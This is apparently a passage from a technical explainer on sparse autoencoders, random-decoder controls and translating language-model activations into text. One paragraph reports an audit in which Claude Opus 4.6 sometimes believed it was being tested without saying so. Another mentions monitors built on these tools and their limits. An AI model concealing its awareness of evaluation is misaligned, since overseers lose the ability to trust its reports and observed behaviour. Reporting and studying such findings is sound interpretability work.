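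The earlier example used three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). An embedding that contains B with strength 2 is (−1, 1.73). Its dot products with A, B and C are −1, 2 and −1. If S keeps only the largest number, the activations are (0, 2, 0), and the decoder returns 2B, the original embedding. Only one feature is active, even though both dimensions of the embedding are non-zero.

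One selection rule, TopK, keeps the k largest numbers for every input. BatchTopK keeps the largest B × k numbers across a batch of B inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one. An older rule replaces negative numbers with zero and adds to the loss a penalty on the sum of the remaining numbers, which also shrinks them. In the Matryoshka version, a subset of the features must also reconstruct the embedding on its own.

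Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid the rotation problem. If someone rotates every embedding and rotates W_enc and W_dec to match, all activations and reconstruction errors stay the same. But an SAE feature, like an embedding dimension, has no semantic label until someone interprets it.

### Selectivity without learning

Benson and colleagues trained SAEs on 100,000 patches of land, each 640 metres square. Their main models had 1,024 features, of which about 16 were active for each pixel. They scored the 672 Matryoshka SAE features that could separate at least one class slightly better than chance. Of these, 88% aligned with at most one of the 20 concept groups, whereas the median raw dimension aligned with 12.

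Only 8% of the features aligned with exactly one group, and 80% aligned with none. A feature that aligns with no group may represent a concept missing from the maps, or it may not represent anything a person would recognize.

The researchers also trained an SAE with fixed, random decoder directions, so only its encoder could learn. In this frozen-decoder control, 89% of the 974 scored features aligned with at most one group. It had 234 features that aligned with at least one group, more than the 136 in the Matryoshka SAE.

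Sparsity explains this result. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction p of a class's pixels and nowhere else. Its AUROC is p + (1 − p)/2, because ties count half, so p must be at least 0.30 to reach 0.65. With 16 of 1,024 features active on each pixel, the average feature is active on only 1.6% of pixels. Most features are therefore active too rarely to align with any broad class, even if their directions are meaningful. Selectivity alone also doesn't prove that training found a meaningful feature.

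Training the decoder did make the reconstructions much more accurate. The table shows how much of the variation in AlphaEarth embeddings remains unexplained with about 16 numbers per pixel.

| Representation | Unexplained variance | Median number of aligned groups |
|---|---|---|
| Raw dimensions | 68% | 12 |
| Principal components | 30% | 9 |
| SAE with frozen random decoder | 22% | 0 |
| Trained Matryoshka SAE | 3% | 0 |

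The best trained SAE, which used BatchTopK, left 2.7% unexplained, about an eighth as much as the frozen-decoder control. On Tessera, the SAE left 8.4% unexplained and the control left 47%. Much of the advantage over PCA comes from choosing different components for each pixel. When Benson and colleagues kept the 16 largest PCA coefficients for each pixel instead of the same 16 components for all pixels, the unexplained share fell from 30% to 12%. The learned directions account for the rest of the advantage.

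Specific features are not necessarily good detectors. For each concept group, the researchers compared the most specific aligned feature with the most specific aligned raw dimension. The raw dimensions separated their groups better, with an average AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.75 for the features. Someone looking for all the water on a map would do better with the raw dimension, even though it also responds to other things.

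Some features also seem to represent location. Three features were active mainly on woody vegetation, and one of them may mark a region rather than a type of forest. The label "boreal forest" seems to fit it, since 91% of its 2,000 most active patches lay in subarctic or continental climates. But when the researchers divided forest patches into random compact regions of the same size, those regions matched climate and vegetation maps about as well as the features did.

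Benson and colleagues used each place's distance from the training data to predict where a model of tree height would make large errors. With AlphaEarth embeddings, distances between SAE activations worked better than distances between raw embeddings in 77 of 88 tests. Here too, an untrained sparse code with random directions gave as large an improvement. For models of elevation, the SAE didn't help.

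### Random controls in language models

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, three of four kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, one of those three, found only three directions, while the fourth kind, TopK, found 99.9% of them.

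When some directions were much more common than others, as is typical of real data, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the others recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. An SAE trained on film reviews might also reconstruct the embeddings well without having a feature for a rare emotion.

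The researchers also gave TopK an advantage by setting k to the true number of active directions, which nobody knows for a real embedding. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes another simulation in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% as k rose from 20 to 50.

Korznikov and colleagues then tested random controls on internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. A language model wrote a description of each feature from the texts that activated it most, and a second model used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate the feature. For BatchTopK on Gemma, the predictions were 90% accurate with a fully trained SAE and 88% accurate with a random control. They conclude that current tests can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

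That control, a "soft-frozen" SAE, was looser than the frozen decoder in the AlphaEarth study. Its directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above. The SAE could therefore learn a great deal, because a direction could reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

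The strictly frozen decoder did clearly worse on some tests. With JumpReLU, a rule that learns a threshold for each feature, it explained 58% of the variance, against 85% after full training. In a test of editing facts, such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan without changing the language people speak there, BatchTopK scored 0.57 to 0.62 with the frozen decoder and 0.72 to 0.74 with a trained one. In at least one setting, single features from either decoder predicted labels with an accuracy of 0.70. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a label by chance.

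Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe a control that randomizes the language model instead of the SAE. In several settings, SAEs had similar interpretability scores whether they were fitted to networks with random weights or to trained networks. Features can look meaningful because the input text has structure, even if the network has learned nothing.

For a known concept, a simple direction may work better than SAE features. In one benchmark in the survey, researchers tried to control which language Llama 3.1 8B answered in. Adding a difference between group averages to the model's internal vector scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, compared with 42.3 for the same method with SAE features. The best settings came from different layers, so the features may not explain the whole gap.

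SAEs can also divide concepts in ways that make features harder to label. In feature splitting, several features share one concept. In absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs where both should be active. For example, a feature for anger might also encode that a sentence is emotional, leaving the general emotion feature at zero for angry sentences. A zero on the emotion feature therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a sentence is unemotional.

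### Sparse autoencoders for text embeddings

Park and colleagues trained SAEs on SimLM's embeddings of 8.8 million text passages and 0.5 million search queries. To test whether a feature had a clear meaning, they took the nine passages that activated it most, added one random passage that didn't activate it, and asked a language model to find the odd one out. With about 32 active features per text, it succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With 128 active features, this fell to 76%.

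However, the reconstructions were more accurate with more active features. When Park and colleagues replaced SimLM's embeddings with reconstructions from 32 features, its average search score dropped from 0.411 to 0.328. With 128 features, it dropped to 0.371. An analyst therefore has to choose between features that are easier to interpret and features that preserve more of what the search engine uses. Interpreting the 86% also requires the score of an SAE with a frozen decoder, since sparsity alone can make features selective.

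Given descriptions of the features and their activations on one passage, people picked the passage out from nine random others 94% of the time. This shows that the descriptions convey the topic, but random passages are easy to tell apart, so passages on the same topic would be a harder test.

In another task, people predicted which of two passages SimLM would rank higher for a query, and were right at least 90% of the time. They saw the passages as well as the descriptions, so their own judgment of relevance could account for much of this accuracy.

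A dot product splits into one term per dimension, but not into one term per feature. If x ≈ Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ and y ≈ Σⱼ uⱼdⱼ, where the d's are the decoder directions and the bias is zero, then

x·y ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢuⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ).

Since the directions overlap, features that the texts don't share also affect the result. For example, a query that contains only A and a document that contains only B have a similarity of −0.5. If each text has 32 active features, the sum has 1,024 terms, at most 32 of which come from shared features. A list of shared features may therefore explain only part of a search result.

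*Xetrieval* (2026) also describes relations between queries and documents through SAE features. Its training data includes embeddings of texts that a language model wrote about each document from three perspectives, an addition meant to make the features more interpretable.

Some applications need only a rough interpretation. LangSAE, a method covered in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, removes features associated with particular languages from multilingual embeddings to help a search engine match texts across languages. Park and colleagues built a search engine that treats the features as keywords. Its best version scored 0.368, higher than SPLADE. Researchers can measure this kind of search performance without naming any of the features.

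An analyst who edits a feature must avoid introducing the SAE's own reconstruction error. If z′ contains the edited activations, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend computing

e′ = e + W_dec(z′ − z)

instead of replacing e with the new reconstruction. Otherwise even an edit that changes nothing would lower search quality, as the reconstructions of SimLM's embeddings did.

### Translating vectors into text

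A translation of an internal vector doesn't require choosing a dimension, direction or feature to name. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the language model under study. The first copy, V, turns an internal vector h into a written description. The second copy, R, turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards both for making

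‖h − R(V(h))‖²

small, so the description has to carry the information in the vector.

By the researchers' measures, the descriptions became more informative as training progressed. For example, they revealed a user's occupation when the model could infer it from context. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these cases with other methods.

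The checks were necessary because training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. A description that lists the topics of the input could produce an accurate reconstruction without revealing how the model uses those topics. The two copies could also, in principle, develop a code that reads like an explanation but carries a different meaning. Each description covers an entire vector, so an analyst can't use it to determine what dimension 17 contributes.

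Other tools read concepts from a vector through a fixed linear map. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which averages the slopes that link small changes in a vector to changes later in the network. They cluster the vectors, compute a separate average for each cluster and give little weight to clusters that produce poor results. In their tests, the new lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. They present the work as preliminary.

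*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained why Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of their mechanisms, but tractable to translate their internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors for its deployed models on such translation tools, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Someone who needs to justify an individual search result or medical prediction should be at least as cautious about a fluent translation.

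### Weaknesses that directions and features share with dimensions

Learned directions and SAE features don't depend on the encoder's axes, but they share most of the other problems with named dimensions. People and language models usually name a feature after reading its most activating texts, as they would name an embedding dimension. A single description may fit several unrelated features. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend testing names on new texts that include difficult near-misses, such as calm sentences about funerals for a feature named "sadness". A direction learned from labels avoids naming after the fact, but it needs the same test in case it tracks another difference between the labeled groups.

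Directions can also change with the dataset. For example, the directions for precipitation differed between the whole United States and small neighbourhoods. SAE features depend on their training data too, and AlphaEarth's regional features could be misleading in a new region.

Several SAE features may still share one concept, and this redundancy can make their importance scores as unstable as those for dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues also cite evidence that the features depend strongly on an SAE's random starting weights and settings, so feature 139 may have no exact counterpart after another training run.

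A new encoder makes old directions and SAE features unusable, even if its embeddings have the same number of dimensions. Directions are easier to replace, because the analyst can run the same labelled sentences through the new encoder and compute the direction again. For SAE features, the analyst must train a new SAE and name its features. A yes/no question keeps its meaning, although the answers from the new encoder may be less accurate.

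Finally, an accurate name is no more evidence of reliance for a direction or feature than it is for a dimension.
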